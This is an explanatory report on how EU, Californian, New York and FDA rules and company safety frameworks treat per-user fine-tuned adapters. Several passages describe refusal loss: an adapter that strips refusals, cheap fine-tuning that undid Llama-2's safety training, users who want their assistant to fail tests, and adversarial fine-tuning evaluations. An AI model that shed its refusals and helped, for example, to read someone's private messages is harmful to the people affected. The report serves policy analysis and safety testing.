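The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The strictest rules for systems cover high-risk uses, including recruitment, education and medical devices. Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements.

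A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that Article 3(23) defines this as a change the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed them.

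Suppose a school buys a system that grades essays and trains an adapter on each teacher's past marks. If the vendor's first assessment covered these adapters and set limits on their effects, the vendor could train a new adapter each week without a new assessment. Schnurr thinks the exception can cover learning from users, but only while the results stay within the risk assessment's limits. An adapter that unexpectedly removed refusals would probably exceed those limits, but the vendor would have to test it to find out.

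These rules don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and until August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices and toys, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A high-risk system released before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Regulators will judge this for each type and model of system, so one user's new adapter probably won't count as a significant change.

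Most personal assistants aren't high-risk systems, so they have no initial assessment to compare a change with. Schnurr describes a company whose HR staff use a general assistant to summarize CVs, and says it is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Personal training could make the question harder, because an adapter trained on a recruiter's emails might learn to favour the candidates the recruiter favours, even though nobody declared recruitment as its purpose.

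When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. He suggested that the guidelines describe the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including fine-tuning on different data, training on new human feedback and replacing safety filters. His paper comes from CERRE, a think tank, and had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

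### A third of the original computing

The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers' duties include keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society.

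If the original provider trains adapters for its users, the result is legally still the same model. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all of a provider's later training as part of one model's lifecycle. The duty to assess systemic risk continues throughout that lifecycle, so the provider of a very powerful model should consider how personal training affects it. But the guidelines don't require a separate test of each adapter.

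Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original. It expects this "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*.

A personal adapter comes nowhere near the threshold. Training takes roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens:

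6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose an app company trains an adapter by making three passes through one user's 200,000 tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 600,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁶

Training the adapter takes about one eight-millionth of the threshold computing, and slightly less in practice because most of the weights stay frozen. More than eight million such adapters would together exceed the threshold, but the guidelines refer to the computing used for "the modification", which most naturally means one adapter at a time.

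The Commission's computing threshold is a poor guide to refusal loss, because a modification far below it can significantly change what a model refuses. Training on 100 harmless list requests undid much of Llama-2's safety training, and that takes far less computing than training on a year of someone's messages. The Commission may still be right that a modification above the threshold will change a model significantly.

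The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, discusses measuring the change in behaviour directly, for example by comparing a model's answers to individual questions before and after a modification. This comparison could reveal refusal loss if the questions included harmful requests, but someone would have to run it on every adapter.

Privacy is still a good reason not to treat every adapter as a new model. The company responsible would have to publish a summary of the training data, which for a personal adapter would be a summary of someone's private messages.

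### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under both laws, that count includes later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Training Llama-3.1-8B took less than 1% of that amount, so adding a personal adapter wouldn't bring it under either law. New York's law originally also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, but a 2026 amendment removed that provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Small phone models are therefore likely to fall outside both laws.

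For larger models, California already requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. New York will require the same from January 1, 2027. California's law, SB 53, doesn't define "substantially modified". A developer could reasonably argue that a few million extra weights don't substantially modify a model with hundreds of billions, but a critic could just as reasonably argue that they do if they removed most of the model's refusals.

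A separate report for each personal model would be of little use. The contents California requires include the developer's website and the model's release date, languages and intended uses (Mayer Brown, 2025). These would be almost the same for every user, and the required contents don't include a refusal rate. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but SB 53 reserves that term for events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Helping someone read another person's text messages is harmful but doesn't meet that definition.

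It is also unclear how these laws treat a company that trains adapters for someone else's frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Training an adapter arguably goes further than these activities. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the law's compute total as the original training run plus any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a literal reading, an app company could become a frontier developer by adding one small adapter to a model that was already over the limit, which lawmakers probably didn't intend.

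### Approving a range of changes

A manufacturer that asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan, which covers changes it intends to make after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how this works for devices that use AI. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

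Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, explains that the changes must be specific, limited and verifiable. The manufacturer has to state how often they may happen, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they are global (the same on every device) or local (for example, different for each hospital or patient). A change that isn't in the plan, or that can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria, needs a new submission.

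Local, automatic changes resemble updates to personal adapters. A plan for a chat assistant might allow one rank-8 adapter per user, with weekly training limited to three passes through the new text. Each updated adapter would have to pass two short tests, one of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. If it failed either test, the user would keep last week's adapter. A regulator could review the plan and results from a few thousand volunteers instead of reviewing a million models.

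Deciding what to test is harder for a chat assistant than for a medical device. A device that looks for tumours in scans does one task, and its manufacturer can check its answers against confirmed diagnoses. A chat assistant can get any request, so its acceptance criteria can cover only a small sample of what people will ask. The changes are also harder to specify, because a device manufacturer knows what kind of scans it will train on, but an assistant's provider doesn't know whether the next user is a gardener or a crime novelist.

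Patients also want their devices to pass the tests, while some users would be pleased if their assistant failed. No US agency approves chat assistants before release, so nobody can authorize a plan. Article 43(4) of the AI Act is the closest legal equivalent, but it covers only high-risk systems.

Even a good plan can fail to cover problems that arise between products. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one vendor updates its system for predicting surgical risk, as its plan allows, and the new scores make another vendor's unchanged alarm system less reliable. Personal models could have a similar problem when a provider updates the base model, because an adapter trained on the old one may behave differently on the new one.

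### What company frameworks cover

Companies usually publish safety results for the model they release, and training that model on a user's data could change those results. OpenAI and Microsoft automatically test fine-tuned models, but these tests are less thorough than the review they give a new release.

The companies also have broader safety frameworks, which focus mainly on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Early versions treated fine-tuning mostly as something that could make a model more capable. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for one after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covered major changes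 in how the company offered a model, such as enabling fine-tuning, if they made earlier safety reports out of date.

Training on a user's data seldom teaches a model anything dangerous, so capability test results should mostly remain valid, but refusal test results may not. A framework that tests only for new capabilities could therefore miss a personal model that has no more dangerous knowledge than the base model but is much more likely to reveal it.

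Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It tested them and concluded that they didn't reach the "High" level in its framework. This kind of test is useful for personal models because it doesn't have to be repeated for each user. If the most dangerous version that OpenAI could make is acceptable, an accidental loss of refusals shouldn't matter much for those two risks. But the same approach can't show that a more capable model is safe to offer if its safety depends on refusals.

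### Who would be responsible for harm?

Suppose someone borrows the allotment society member's assistant and learns from it how to read a neighbour's text messages. If they read the messages, they are responsible for doing so. It is less clear whether the neighbour could also hold a company responsible. The AI Act sets duties and fines for companies but doesn't provide compensation for victims.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts can consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a defect came from a later update if it controlled that update.

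The table gives a tentative reading of how the directive would apply to personal models.

| Who trains the adapter | Who is probably liable | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider, on its own servers | The provider | How much refusal loss makes a model defective |
| An app company, through a fine-tuning service | The app company, perhaps together with the provider | How they would share the cost |
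| The user's phone, running the provider's software | The provider | Whether a provider controls an adapter it never sees |
| The user, deliberately, with their own tools | Probably not the provider | Whether the provider should have made refusals harder to remove |

The neighbour might still get nothing under the directive, which covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not a breach of privacy alone. They would have to rely on privacy or negligence law, which varies between countries. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give individual victims a right to sue, and American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product.

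It may also be impossible to show what the model would have refused on the day of the conversation if the provider has since replaced the adapter, or if the adapter existed only on a phone. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, but a company can't disclose an adapter that it deleted or never had.

The AI Act also leaves it unclear who counts as the provider when a user's data changes a high-risk system. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its new provider and takes on the provider's duties. If a recruiter's ratings retrain a hiring tool in a way its vendor never planned, the recruiter's employer could be the one that modified it, because its employee supplied the ratings. But the vendor wrote the software that turned those ratings into new weights, and the employer may not know that the weights have changed.
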